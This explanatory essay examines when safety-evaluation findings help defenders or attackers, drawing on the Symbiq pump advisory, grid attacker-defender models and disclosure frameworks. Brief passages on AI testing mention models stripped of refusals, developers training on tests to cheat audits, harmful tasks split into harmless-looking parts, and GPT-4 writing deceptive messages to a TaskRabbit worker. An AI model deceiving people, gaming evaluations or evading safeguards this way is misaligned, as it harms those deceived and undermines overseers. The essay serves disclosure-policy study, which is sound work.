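# Dual-use knowledge in safety evaluation: how findings protect and endanger where harm is physical

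## What is a safety evaluation, and what does it produce?

A safety evaluation is a planned test or analysis of how a system could fail, or of how someone could make it cause harm. Grid operators, chemical companies, medical device makers, biologists who study dangerous diseases and AI developers all carry out safety evaluations. The results help owners decide what to repair, but they can also help an attacker find weaknesses to exploit, so evaluators have to decide how much to write down, whom to tell and when.

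In 2015, for example, the US government warned of a weakness in the Symbiq, a Hospira pump that delivers medication into a patient's vein. CISA's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015), an advisory archived by the federal cybersecurity agency, reports that an independent researcher, Billy Rios, found a flaw that could let an attacker control the pump remotely. The American Hospital Association (2015) passed on a warning from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that an unauthorized user could reach the pump through the hospital's network and change the dose. The FDA knew of no hospital where this had happened, but it urged hospitals to switch to other pumps as soon as possible.

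Rios's report could help Hospira change the pumps' settings, help hospitals decide which pumps to take off the network, and help the FDA decide how urgently to warn hospitals, but it could also help someone who wanted to injure a patient.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use on purpose to cause harm. Defenders are people who can reduce the harm from a vulnerability, and attackers are people who would use it to cause harm. Both terms describe what people do with their knowledge, whatever their job. A hospital technician who exploits a flaw out of a grudge is an attacker, and a hobbyist who finds a flaw in a pump and reports it to the manufacturer is a defender. A finding is anything that an evaluation establishes, from the fact that a weakness exists to a full account of how to use it. Findings are dual-use when they can be used both for harm and for protection or some other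 benefit.

Many dangerous faults are not vulnerabilities. According to *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026), the manufacturer BD retested the tubing sets for another hospital pump and found that some performed significantly worse than it had told customers, mostly at very low flow rates. Staff might not recognize the tubing as the cause when a patient's condition changed. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, although BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths by August 2026. The possible injury is much the same as with the Symbiq, but no attacker is involved. A nurse who reads BD's letter learns which sets to avoid, and a malicious outsider gains almost nothing, so BD had little reason to withhold anything.

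Evaluators use several methods. In a hazard analysis, engineers examine a design part by part to work out what could go wrong and what would result. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. In a red-team exercise, a team acts as an attacker with a particular goal and may target staff and procedures as well as machines. (AI developers usually use the term more narrowly, to mean trying to get a model to produce harmful output.) A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare one system with another or with human experts. An uplift study measures how much a tool improves people's performance on a task, compared with a control group.

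Rios's work was closest to a penetration test, though Rios was an outsider. But an evaluation can produce something an attacker would want without imitating an attack. People may write a hazard analysis without thinking about attackers at all, yet its list of the worst possible accidents is also a list of outcomes that someone could try to bring about. Benchmarks and uplift studies often produce a number without identifying a particular flaw, but that number is still a finding because it bears on whether a danger exists and how large it is.

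### The layers of a finding

The Symbiq finding had at least five parts, and each had a different value to defenders than to attackers, though people speak of publishing or withholding "the finding" as a single thing.

| Layer | What the authorities published about the pump | Value to defenders | Value to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | The Symbiq has one | A reason to check their pumps and plan for replacements | Assurance that a search would succeed |
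| Where it is | Version 3.13 and earlier; no other Hospira system | A hospital can tell whether it owns an affected pump | A much smaller area to search |
| How bad the result would be | Remote control of the pump, with possible harm to patients; a severity score of 7.1 out of 10 | Helps them choose what to repair first | Helps them choose a target |
| How someone would use it | A brief general description; an attacker would need medium skill | The manufacturer can reproduce the flaw and test a repair | Saves most of the work |
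| How to repair it | Take the pump off the network, limit access to it, switch to another pump | Most of what a hospital needs | Little, apart from hints about the location |

The severity layer was less complete than the 7.1 score suggests. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security specialists use to rank flaws from 0 to 10. The version used here rates damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the Symbiq, the raters put the loss of integrity as complete and the other two losses at zero, meaning that the pump's data would stay private and the pump would keep running, but an unauthorized person could control it. The calculation does not include harm to patients. CISA left that assessment to the hospitals, noting that the impact depended on factors unique to each organization. Only a hospital knows which of its patients depend on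 which pumps, so Rios never had some of the most sensitive information about severity.

Evaluators can't simply publish the repair for defenders and withhold the method from attackers, because each side can use both kinds of information. Taking a Symbiq pump off the network meant that staff had to update its drug library (the stored list of drugs and their dose limits) by hand, which CISA described as labor-intensive and prone to entry error. A hospital that followed the advice to disconnect the pump accepted some risk of an accidental wrong dose to lower the risk of a malicious one. To judge whether this was worthwhile, it needed to know roughly how hard the attack was, which belongs to the layer about use. Protective steps can also help attackers, because they name the things to close off, and a careful reader can work backward from them to the weakness.

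The value of a layer also depends on what is already public. The flaw Rios found gave an attacker control of the pump when combined with other vulnerabilities, which the government had described in an earlier advisory. An evaluator who judged the new flaw alone could have rated it too low.

Official warnings tend to combine some layers and leave out others. When the FDA issues a safety communication about a device, it describes the vulnerability and recommends actions for patients, providers and manufacturers, while trying not to cause unnecessary worry. Because the layers can be separated, evaluators can also give different groups different amounts of detail about the same finding, a practice called tiered access. The government staggered the release of the Symbiq advisory, posting it on a secure portal on June 23, 2015, and making it public afterward. It helped defenders that hospitals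 already had to replace the pump, because Hospira had announced in 2013 that it would retire it in May 2015 and have it off the market by December.

### What a test leaves behind

A finding is knowledge that a report can contain, but a test usually also produces data, tools, trained people and sometimes altered systems. In the Symbiq case, Kyle Kamke of the firm Ramparts helped develop what CISA's advisory called a proof-of-exploit, a working demonstration that the flaw was real. The same advisory recorded no known public exploit for the flaw. Keeping the demonstration from becoming public depended on how carefully a few people guarded their work.

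A demonstration of that kind is a tool, and a person who obtains a copy may need little of the understanding that went into it. The people who built the tool keep their skills even if it is deleted. AI testers may also train a copy of a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so as to learn what the model could do without its safeguards, and that copy is then more dangerous than anything in their report. Even a benchmark that tests dangerous knowledge needs an answer key, which contains some of that knowledge.

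*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 US National Academies study of how hostile groups might misuse biology, described two risks in advanced research. Someone could steal or divert dangerous organisms from a laboratory, or use the results, knowledge or techniques to create new threats. American law at the time dealt mainly with theft. Acts of 2001 and 2002 provided for laboratories to register certain pathogens, barred some people from possessing them and covered the physical security of the most dangerous ones. Guidelines for genetic engineering protected laboratory workers and the surrounding environment, but the study found that they did not address misuse of the tools, technology or knowledge. It also found that no body had the authority to assess an experiment's potential for misuse before scientists carried it out.

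### Information hazards

The danger in findings is called an information hazard, a term from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The word "true" excludes rumors and propaganda, which cause harm in other ways. The word "potential" matters more for evaluators. It means an unpublished report in a locked drawer is already a hazard, because someone may leak or steal it.

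Bostrom sorted these hazards in several ways, including by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which even without such detail can be all the guidance a capable developer needs. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. Once one country had built a nuclear bomb, for example, others knew that the effort could succeed. In the pump's case, a complete account of how to use the flaw would be a data hazard, while the mere fact that an outsider could change a dose over the network is closer to an idea hazard.

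An attention hazard can arise even when no one reveals anything new. Bostrom argued that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search widely for the most effective, and anyone who singles out a few potent ones shortens that search. This is especially awkward for safety evaluation because regulators most want a ranked list of the worst weaknesses. News coverage can also help both defenders and attackers. Lotz (2026), in *It's not just supermarkets*, connected a string of cyberattacks on refrigerators with similar vulnerabilities in health care. Hospitals that store vaccines should know about that connection, but it could also lead attackers who had thought only of supermarkets to consider hospitals.

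An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An evaluator who visibly withholds a finding may likewise draw attention to it, although readers still lack the details.

Bostrom's paper is a catalogue of harms. Bostrom did not try to establish how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. He writes only that "one likes to believe" that studying dangers reduces them overall. The typology helps identify what kind of risk a given sentence in a report creates. Whether to print the sentence depends on how much it would help each side, and judging that requires evidence from particular cases.

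### Where the term "dual-use" comes from

The term "dual use" began in trade policy, before people worried about research findings. In 1949, early in the Cold War, Western governments created CoCom to coordinate their limits on exports to communist countries. According to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, CoCom controlled three categories of products: munitions, nuclear energy and dual use. A National Academies glossary of export-control terms applies "dual use" to technology or products with both military and commercial applications. A machine tool that could cut parts for tractors or tanks would be a typical case. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* notes that the European Commission and the US government have kept similar definitions.

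Export controls have always covered technical data as well as physical goods. The same glossary's entry for technical data includes blueprints, operating manuals and even know-how. But the system assumed that every transfer had a recipient. An exporter applied for permission to send an item to a particular consignee, who might have to declare its intended use, and officials could check whether the consignee was reputable.

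The meaning of "dual use" widened in 2004. The National Academies committee on biotechnology wrote of technologies that people could use "legitimately for human betterment" and misuse for bioterrorism. This contrast between good and bad purposes need not involve armies. In March of that year, the US government set up an advisory board on biosecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* quotes the board's charter, which defines dual-use research as "biological research with legitimate scientific purpose that may be misused" to threaten public health or national security. The label now covered research itself, and a published result has no specific recipient to check.

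Some analysts at the University of Maryland went further and proposed oversight of well-meant research that could cause harm by accident as well as through malice. There are good reasons to review both kinds of risk, but it helps to separate them when deciding what to publish, because the remedy for an accidental fault like BD's is usually to tell as many users as possible, while publicizing a vulnerability widely may do damage.

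### Which fields share the problem

Power grids, chemical plants, physical devices and biology have different engineers, regulators and habits of secrecy, but they belong together because when a safeguard fails, people are hurt or equipment is wrecked, and nobody can undo it. A company can restore a lost file from a copy, but nobody can restore a vaccine that spoiled in a warm refrigerator or take back a wrong dose that a patient has received. AI models also belong in this group, though less directly, because a person might use a model's answers about chemistry or biology to cause a poisoning or an outbreak. Developers therefore test models for chemical and biological danger. In all these fields, an evaluator who publishes too much cannot take the information back, but publishing too little may keep defenders from preventing an injury.

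## Why does one finding help both defenders and attackers?

Protecting a power grid and wrecking one both require working out which breakdowns would do the most damage. That shared question accounts for much of the overlap between defense and attack. The rest comes from what people do with a finding afterward, when they rank it against other findings, combine it with outside facts, reuse the tools behind it or talk about it.

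### Planning a defense by planning the attack

Grid engineers usually check that a grid can still meet all demand after any one component fails. In *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (2006), Brown, Carlyle and colleagues warned that a system can pass this kind of test and still be easy to cripple on purpose. Random faults rarely hit the worst combination of parts, but an attacker can look for it and target it.

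Brown and colleagues, who worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School, therefore replaced chance with an opponent. In their attacker-defender model, the attacker moves first and disables a limited number of components, such as power lines. The operator then runs whatever is left as cheaply as possible, and unmet demand counts as a cost. The attacker foresees this response and picks the components that make the operator's best result as bad as it can be:

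max over *x* of ( min over *y* of *c*·*y* )

Here *x* is the attack plan, with a 1 for each component the attacker disables and a 0 for every other. The operator's plan is *y*, which can use only the components that *x* leaves working, and *c*·*y* is what that plan costs. A planner who wants to choose defenses adds a step at the front, in which *w* marks the components to protect:

min over *w* of ( max over *x* of ( min over *y* of *c*·*y* ) )

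To find the best defense, a computer proposes a set of protections, finds the best attack against them and adds that attack to a list. It then looks for protections that hold up better against the whole list, and repeats the process. This method has to produce a series of good attacks to reach the best defense. One of them is the best attack on the system with the new protections in place, so the results stay sensitive even after the owner has followed every recommendation.

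Brown and colleagues tried the method on a hypothetical grid with 69 lines, where the attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the best attack cost about $915,000 an hour, nearly all of it for power that customers didn't get. The best set of eight lines to protect included only two of the four cut in that attack, and it reduced the loss from the best remaining attack to about $421,000 an hour. When the researchers required the plan to protect all four, which seems sensible, the loss was about $538,000, almost 28 percent higher.

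Because a finding can help both sides, it is hard to give defenders a safe summary. A grid operator who hears only about the worst attack may protect the wrong lines. To do better, the operator needs the model and the data behind it, but an attacker could use them to plan a new attack.

However, the model can't be used to decide whether to publish, because Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who already understands the system perfectly and so would learn nothing from publication. They consider this assumption prudent, since a defender who prepares for such an attacker can do no worse against a less knowledgeable one. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) noted a similar pattern in other research on defense. Truthful disclosure was preferable in a model where both sides had complete information, but secrecy or deception could be better in a one-round game where the defender knew something the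 attacker did not.

### Lists, alarms and collections of facts

Owners can seldom repair every weakness at once, so they ask evaluators which to fix first. Evaluators usually rank the weaknesses by how much harm each failure would do, and an attacker who wants to do the most harm would use the same ranking.

In December 2010, WikiLeaks published a confidential State Department cable listing hundreds of facilities in more than 60 foreign countries that the US government considered vital. P.J. Crowley, a State Department spokesman, said releasing it amounted to giving "a targeting list" to groups like al-Qaeda (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. calls a WikiLeaks posting a hit list for al-Qaeda*, 2010). WikiLeaks replied that more than 2.5 million people already had access to the list and that it contained no specific locations or vulnerabilities (Democracy Now!, *Leaked Cables Include Extensive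 Infrastructure List*, 2010).

Crowley and WikiLeaks could both have been right. The list revealed something about how severe the harm could be, but not where the weaknesses were or how to exploit them. An attacker would have had a better idea of where to start, but still had most of the work to do.

A ranked list may even suit attackers better than defenders. Brown and colleagues point out that the best set of things to protect can change completely as the budget grows. For example, a town with one bomb-disposal truck would keep it in the middle, but a town with two might keep neither there. A defender who works down a list one item at a time can therefore end up with a poor combination, while an attacker who can strike only once may need only the top entry.

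Restricting access to such lists helps, but it also makes the place where officials store them worth attacking. In June 2024, CISA (2024) told chemical companies that an attacker had broken into the online system they had used to submit vulnerability assessments and security plans, some dating back to 2007. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that anyone had taken data, but it notified the companies because it couldn't rule out that someone had seen their submissions.

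Repairs can also reveal which sites are weakest. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, analyzed a game in which the defender knows how weak a site is and the attacker doesn't. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage if an attack comes, but it may show the attacker that the site is weak and make an attack more likely. Powell found that when weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones, the defender generally does best to spend as if it had no special knowledge of the weakness. When weak sites are easier to improve, repairing them may be worthwhile even if it reveals that they are weak.

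Safeguards that detect harm, such as alarms, inspections and screening systems, often depend on intruders not knowing what the guards are looking for. A fence, by contrast, still stops people who know how high it is. A complete record of what a detector catches also shows, by elimination, what it misses. Defenders need that record to decide where to add a second safeguard, but an attacker could use it to get past the first.

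American courts face a similar problem. *Law Enforcement Privilege*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes a doctrine that lets police and prosecutors conceal how some investigative methods work, on the grounds that the methods would stop working if they were widely known. The article warns that this secrecy can keep defendants from examining the evidence against them. The same objection applies to safety testing, because an owner who hides how a detector works also keeps outsiders from discovering its flaws.

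Facts that are harmless separately can become sensitive when combined. Gizmodo pointed out that the facilities on the 2010 list weren't secret and that a simple web search would locate most of them. The government had added the selection. In exercises run by Brown and colleagues, teams of military students gathered data on real infrastructure strictly from public sources, which often contained everything needed to plan a devastating attack. The researchers advised anyone who runs a public website to have an independent team study it as an attacker would, because an official who reviews one page at a time could approve every page and still miss what they reveal together. Similar worries led the US government to hold back a study of the power grid.

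AI developers face this problem in reverse. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI specialists, notes that people can break some harmful tasks into individually harmless parts. A model that considers each request separately might help with every part.

How much a compilation helps an attacker depends on how much effort it saves. A list of well-known places saves little, but a working model of how hundreds of components depend on one another could save a lot.

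### What testers leave for others to use

Other people may be able to reuse the data and tools that a test leaves behind. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, gave an early account of how this could happen with AI. They named four kinds of material that could spread dangerous capabilities:

- Results may demonstrate a new offensive technology and encourage others to invest in it.
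- Test datasets may serve as training material for someone who wants a more dangerous model.
- Elicitation techniques, meaning the prompts and extra training that bring out a model's hidden abilities, may work on similar models elsewhere.
- Models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous, in order to study them, are a risk in themselves.

The danger is greater when testers have added something new. Shevlane and colleagues urged particular caution with elicitation techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop. They also distinguished between training a dangerous model with off-the-shelf methods and inventing new methods to do so. They compared the second to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, and thought it might need very high security.

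The *Singapore Consensus* similarly separates the warning from the method. A company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse in a new system may want to inform even its competitors, so they can reduce it. But methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of the system could be too sensitive to share.

Shevlane and colleagues also listed three hazards that don't require a malicious outsider. A developer that sees a rival's results may rush its own model out and spend less time on safety. Developers may train their models on published tests, by accident or to cheat an audit, and the models will then pass without being any safer. The paper compares the cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggests keeping some tests private. A test can also do harm while it runs. In one test of GPT-4, evaluators used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit,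 a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The paper supports its list with arguments and examples but doesn't measure how often these hazards occur.

Some security specialists think sharing tools helps defenders on balance. A 2026 opinion piece in SC Media argued that restricting demonstration code leaves the ability to exploit a flaw with well-resourced attackers, while publishing it gives security teams the same information as their adversaries. This argument is reasonable when defenders can act on the code as quickly as attackers can, as they often can with software, but it is weaker for a hospital that has to buy new pumps.

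Failed attempts are useful to others too, because they shorten a search. Suppose there are 20 plausible ways to defeat a safeguard and only one works. Someone who tries them in random order will need 10.5 attempts on average. If evaluators publish 12 that failed, eight remain and the average drops to 4.5. Publishing those failures saves an attacker more than half the attempts, even if the evaluators withhold the one that succeeded.

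Defenders also benefit from a record of failures, since they can avoid repeating expensive or dangerous tests and focus on what nobody has tried. If all 20 methods fail, publishing the results may discourage attackers altogether. But evaluators can rarely be sure their list is complete, and a long list of failures could show a patient attacker what is left to try.

Finally, a report can create an attention hazard. In one of Bostrom's examples, a country's public debate about defense concentrates on one type of weapon, and an adversary may conclude that the weapon is promising. News coverage can add to the problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article about the alarm over the 2010 list named many of the entries, so its readers learned about some of them without opening the leaked cable.

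### An example with three sites

A small calculation shows how these effects can work against one another. Suppose an attacker can strike one of three sites. A successful strike would do 90 units of damage at the first site, 60 at the second and 30 at the third. The defender can harden only one site, and a strike on a hardened site does no damage.

If nobody has tested the sites, the defender hardens one at random and the attacker strikes one at random. Hitting an open site causes an average loss of 60, and the attacker has a one-in-three chance of picking the hardened one, so the expected loss is 40. The table compares this with the results after a test, assuming that the attacker can see which sites are hardened only when the ranking is public.

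| Situation | Hardened | Attacker's choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | One site at random | Random | 40 |
| Private test | The 90 site | Random | 30 |
| Published ranking | The 90 site | The 60 site | 60 |
| Published ranking that brings a second repair | The 90 and 60 sites | The 30 site | 30 |

The private test helps because the defender no longer wastes the repair on a minor site. Publishing the ranking without a second repair doubles the loss from 30 to 60, which is worse than if nobody had run the test. If publication persuades someone to pay for a second repair, the loss falls back to 30.

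So publication is worthwhile only if it leads to extra repair, and here it takes a lot. If *p* is the chance that publication gets the second site hardened, the expected loss is 60 − 30*p*. This is lower than the expected loss with no test once *p* is above two-thirds, but it equals the expected loss with the private test only when *p* is 1. To beat the private test, publication would need some chance of getting all three sites hardened.

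These results depend heavily on what the attacker knew beforehand. Suppose the attacker already knew the ranking and the defender didn't. The attacker would attack the 90 site, which random hardening leaves open two times out of three, so the expected loss would be 60. Publishing the test and then making one repair also leaves a loss of 60, so publication does no damage in this case, and a second repair would halve the loss.

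The defender could also publish the ranking and hide the repair. Suppose it secretly hardens the 90 site with probability 0.6 and the 60 site with probability 0.4. The expected damage from a strike is then 36 at either of those sites and 30 at the smallest. Even an attacker who knows these probabilities can't expect to do more than 36 in damage, compared with 60 when the repair is visible. Brown and colleagues likewise concluded that secrecy can be valuable, because an attacker who doesn't know where the defenses are may strike a target that is almost invulnerable. This works only if the defender can keep the repair hidden, which may be difficult if it involves a new wall.

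The table also assumes that attackers without a ranking choose at random, but they may choose better than that. Kyle Hunt and three colleagues tested how people respond to information about defenses in *On the Disclosure of Defensive Posture* (2025). Nearly 1,000 participants played pirates who could raid one of two beaches, or neither, after an official statement about where the island's queen had placed her defenses. They knew the statement might be false. Richter (2025) reports in *New study provides insights for counterterrorism management* that players were more likely to attack a beach they believed was unprotected, which fits the third row of the table.

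But when players learned that the queen valued one beach more, they assumed she had defended it, even if nobody had told them. An attacker who could guess which of the three sites was the largest might avoid it for the same reason, even after a private test. If that attacker then chose at random between the other two, the expected loss would be 45 instead of 30.

Players were also more likely to stay home when they believed both beaches had defenses, even when they were wrong. The table covers only attackers who always strike, so it leaves this out and may understate the value of publicizing strong defenses. Still, a game about treasure is only weak evidence of how a terrorist group would behave.

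The three-site example also uses the same numbers for the defender's losses and the attacker's gains. The *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2008) describes a more general game, with separate figures for each, any number of sites and a budget to divide among them. Separate figures matter because a government that misjudges how attackers value its targets may spend too much on the most prized ones or leave the lesser ones undefended, as Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) found in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*.

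### Findings that favor one side

Some findings help mainly defenders. The recall of BD's infusion tubing, for example, helped nurses identify which sets to avoid but gave an attacker almost nothing to use. The problem was a manufacturing fault, and anyone who wanted to exploit it would already need access to a patient's equipment.

Evaluators can easily mistake a warning that could help an attacker for one that is only about an accident. Brown and colleagues found that many companies confused random acts of nature with the acts of an intelligent attacker who watches their preparations. A report that a storm could black out a city by bringing down two particular power lines seems to be about an accident, but a person could cut the same lines. The evaluator has to ask whether someone could create the dangerous conditions on purpose, and whether the report would make that easier.

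Some repairs reveal nothing about the weakness that prompted them. After the intrusion into the chemical-security system, CISA advised account holders to change any password they had also used elsewhere. That is good advice for almost anyone, so an attacker can learn nothing from it about a particular chemical plant. An owner can similarly avoid singling out a weak site by making the same improvement at every site, but then also pays for improvements at sites that didn't need them.

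Findings about attackers can also help defenders. According to *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, US officials have argued that publishing the traces of computer intrusions forces the intruders to develop new tools and techniques, which uses up their limited resources. Other organizations can also check their systems for the same traces. But the intruders learn that someone has noticed them, and once they change their methods, the published traces become less useful.

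Other findings help attackers more than defenders, at least for a while. If nobody can repair a weakness, publishing it can't lead to the second repair that rescued the defender in the three-site example. Evaluators may still want to tell the people who can watch for an attack or limit the damage, but they have much less reason to tell everyone else unless outsiders are likely to find the weakness on their own.

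## When does disclosure help defenders more than attackers?

Before publishing a weakness, an evaluator has to estimate whether outsiders would find it anyway, how many attackers could use it, whether anyone can repair it, and how fast the repair would spread. Researchers have proposed three models for weighing these factors, and each later model clarifies something the previous one left vague.

### Swire's matrix

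Programmers and soldiers have long given opposite advice about secrecy. Many programmers say "there is no security through obscurity," because a system gets safer when outsiders can inspect it and point out its flaws. Military planners tend to agree with the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships." Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when each side is right.

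*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a 2004 article by Swire that Cybersecurity Wiki summarizes under the same title, sorts disclosures into four cases based on how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders. Disclosure can help attackers by alerting them to something they would otherwise have missed, and defenders by teaching them how to fix a weakness or by alerting more of them to it.

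| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Publishing information that is already public does little to help attackers or defenders. The open-source case favors publication, and the military case favors secrecy, since an army that reveals where it buried its mines helps the enemy and learns very little in return. Information sharing is the difficult case because disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot, so defenders would like to tell only one another. The Symbiq pump probably belongs here, and the staggered release of its advisory gave some defenders a head start.

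Swire thought that advocates of open source assumed disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defenses, and spreads those defenses to other people. Secrecy becomes more useful when any of these assumptions is false. Publishing the flaw in Hospira's Symbiq pump could have helped an attacker, and it could do little to improve the pump's design because Hospira was already retiring it, but it did spread the warning to hospitals.

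The value of disclosure also depends on how the defenders are organized. An army can identify its members and order them to improve their defenses, so it has little need to tell the public. Disclosure does more good when a product has many independent users and nobody can privately reach the friendly ones or order them to act. Swire also argued that secrecy fails sooner when attackers can probe a defense easily and repeatedly, as they often can with computers.

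The matrix has no numbers, and its inputs are hard to judge. *Swire on Disclosure*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objected that Swire had underestimated how hard it is to know what attackers learn from each attack. A defender who guesses too low may respond too slowly, assuming that an attacker needs weeks to work something out. In a reply on the blog, Swire agreed that what attackers learn is often hard to estimate. Aitel (2004), a security specialist, thought Swire was wrong to see no necessary difference between computer and physical security, since people notice a stolen chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. If Aitel is right, the owner of a computer system has less evidence about what attackers already know than the owner of physical property does.

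System owners may also favor their own interests when they decide what to disclose. Swire (2001) argued in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more about their systems than is best for society. Government agencies have a similar incentive because they face no competition.

### When a government should publish a weakness

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, the political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010) modeled this comparison as a contest between a government and a terrorist group. They thought that officials usually considered only half of the problem, asking whether terrorists could use a piece of information and withholding it if they could.

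Some information is general, meaning that people can analyze it to find weaknesses nobody has identified yet. In 2003, doctoral student Sean Gorman used public sources to map America's fiber-optic network and identify its choke points. Terrorists could presumably have used his analysis, but it also pointed to inexpensive ways to make the network more resilient.

Shapiro and Siegel studied general information by imagining terrorists and a government both searching a limited pool of targets, with each release speeding up both searches. Terrorists who keep looking may find a better target, but looking costs them money, and meanwhile the government is finding and defending targets too. At some point the drawbacks of waiting outweigh the benefits, and the terrorists attack the best target they have found. If the government searches much faster than they do, they have little reason to search for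 long and will seldom hit the most valuable targets. If the terrorists search much faster, any release of general information is bad.

Shapiro and Siegel thought the government side would usually be faster to make use of disclosed information, because it can draw on universities, companies and independent analysts, while a small underground group can do almost no research. Their best example was an analysis of US-VISIT, a fingerprint system for catching known terrorists at the border. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used performance data that a federal agency had posted online to show that terrorists could defeat the system. They also proposed a change that would improve the system even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked, and the program began adopting a version of that change. US-VISIT's managers had never considered the weakness, so they had no reason to send the data privately to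 people who could find it.

Other information is about a particular target whose weakness the government already knows. Publishing it makes attackers more likely to know about the site, but may also lead someone to protect it. Let *k* be the chance that attackers know about the site and *s* the chance that an attack on it would succeed. The expected loss is then proportional to *k* × *s*. Suppose, for illustration, that publication raises *k* to 1 but reduces *s* from 0.5 to 0.3. Publication then lowers the expected loss only if *k* was already above 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent.

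To estimate *k*, Shapiro and Siegel suggest checking whether a casual observer could notice the weakness or an internet search would turn it up. For example, anyone can read the hazard labels on the trucks and rail cars that enter a chemical plant. But a gap in what an airport's explosives detector catches would take substantial research to discover, so a government should keep it secret.

The fall in *s* tends to be largest when the owner would otherwise do too little. If terrorists caused a toxic release at a chemical plant, the owner would expect to pay for repairs to the plant but probably not for all the medical care, cleanup and lost business nearby. An owner who considers only the company's own losses will therefore spend too little on protection, and disclosing the weakness privately doesn't change that incentive. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US regulators revised the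 list of threats that commercial nuclear plants had to be able to defeat. They left out some weapons listed as threats in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought defending against them was too expensive. Everyone who needed to know about those weapons already did, but the industry still resisted stricter standards. Shapiro and Siegel credit public reports on the plants' weaknesses with helping to overcome that resistance.

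In a survey of 186 American homeland security officials, two-thirds said that secrecy had increased since 2000, but 60 percent thought the changes had done nothing for public safety or made it worse. Just over half thought a political backlash was very likely if they released information about a weakness that someone then attacked. All were alumni of one training program, and their impressions don't measure safety. Still, their fear of a backlash suggests one reason governments might withhold too much. The public may blame an official when an attack follows a disclosure, but it seldom learns when secrecy kept a weakness from being repaired.

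The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that defenders are better at analysis than attackers. That was reasonable when the attackers were the terrorist groups of 2010, but it is less convincing when the attacker is a hostile state or a small group with access to a capable AI model.

### The attackers who gain most

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) built their framework around the wide differences in skill among attackers. They asked whether AI researchers should publish work that others could misuse, but most of the factors in their framework apply to any finding.

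The framework's first factor on the attackers' side is prior possession, meaning whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. The second is their ability to apply it. They have to notice the publication and understand it, and they may still need money, equipment and further knowledge before they can do harm. Attackers can also convert some defensive knowledge to their own use, as when the design of a detector shows them how to avoid it.

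Publication helps moderately capable attackers most. The least capable can't use the finding, and the most capable would have discovered it without help. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between a "Goldilocks zone." Its width depends on what the evaluator publishes. A scientific insight that only a handful of people could have reached is useful even to very skilled attackers. Working code extends the zone to people with almost no expertise, but adds little for experts who could have written it from the description. An evaluator who publishes the idea but withholds the code protects only against less skilled attackers, and perhaps not for long, since other people may write the code.

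Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should consider all the likely attackers, most of whom have fewer resources than a state. This is their reply to the common argument that a hostile state could make the same discovery. They also reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, because if everyone reasoned that way, nobody would ever hold anything back. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

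As with attackers, how much defenders gain from disclosure depends on what they already know and whether they can apply the information. A warning is redundant if they already know about the danger. The benefit also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to distribute.

These last factors explain why publication works well for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the weakness completely, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices, hotels and apartment buildings. The researcher saw no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and people would have had to change the locks by hand in buildings all over the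 world. Locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible. In some fields the knowledge has almost no defensive use. For instance, the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would be bad for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits that nobody can patch. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, they exploited the way people recognize one another by voice. Their paper offers arguments and examples but no measurements, and it deliberately leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a publication that is slightly bad for security could still be worthwhile.

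### How long a weakness stays open

The framework lists the factors that matter but doesn't show how they trade off. A small timing model can show this for two of them, rediscovery and repair. The model is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose an evaluator finds a weakness that takes *T* years to repair. Call the system exposed when attackers know about the weakness and nobody has repaired it yet. If the evaluator publishes immediately, attackers know from the first day, so the system is exposed for the whole repair:

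exposed time if public = *T*

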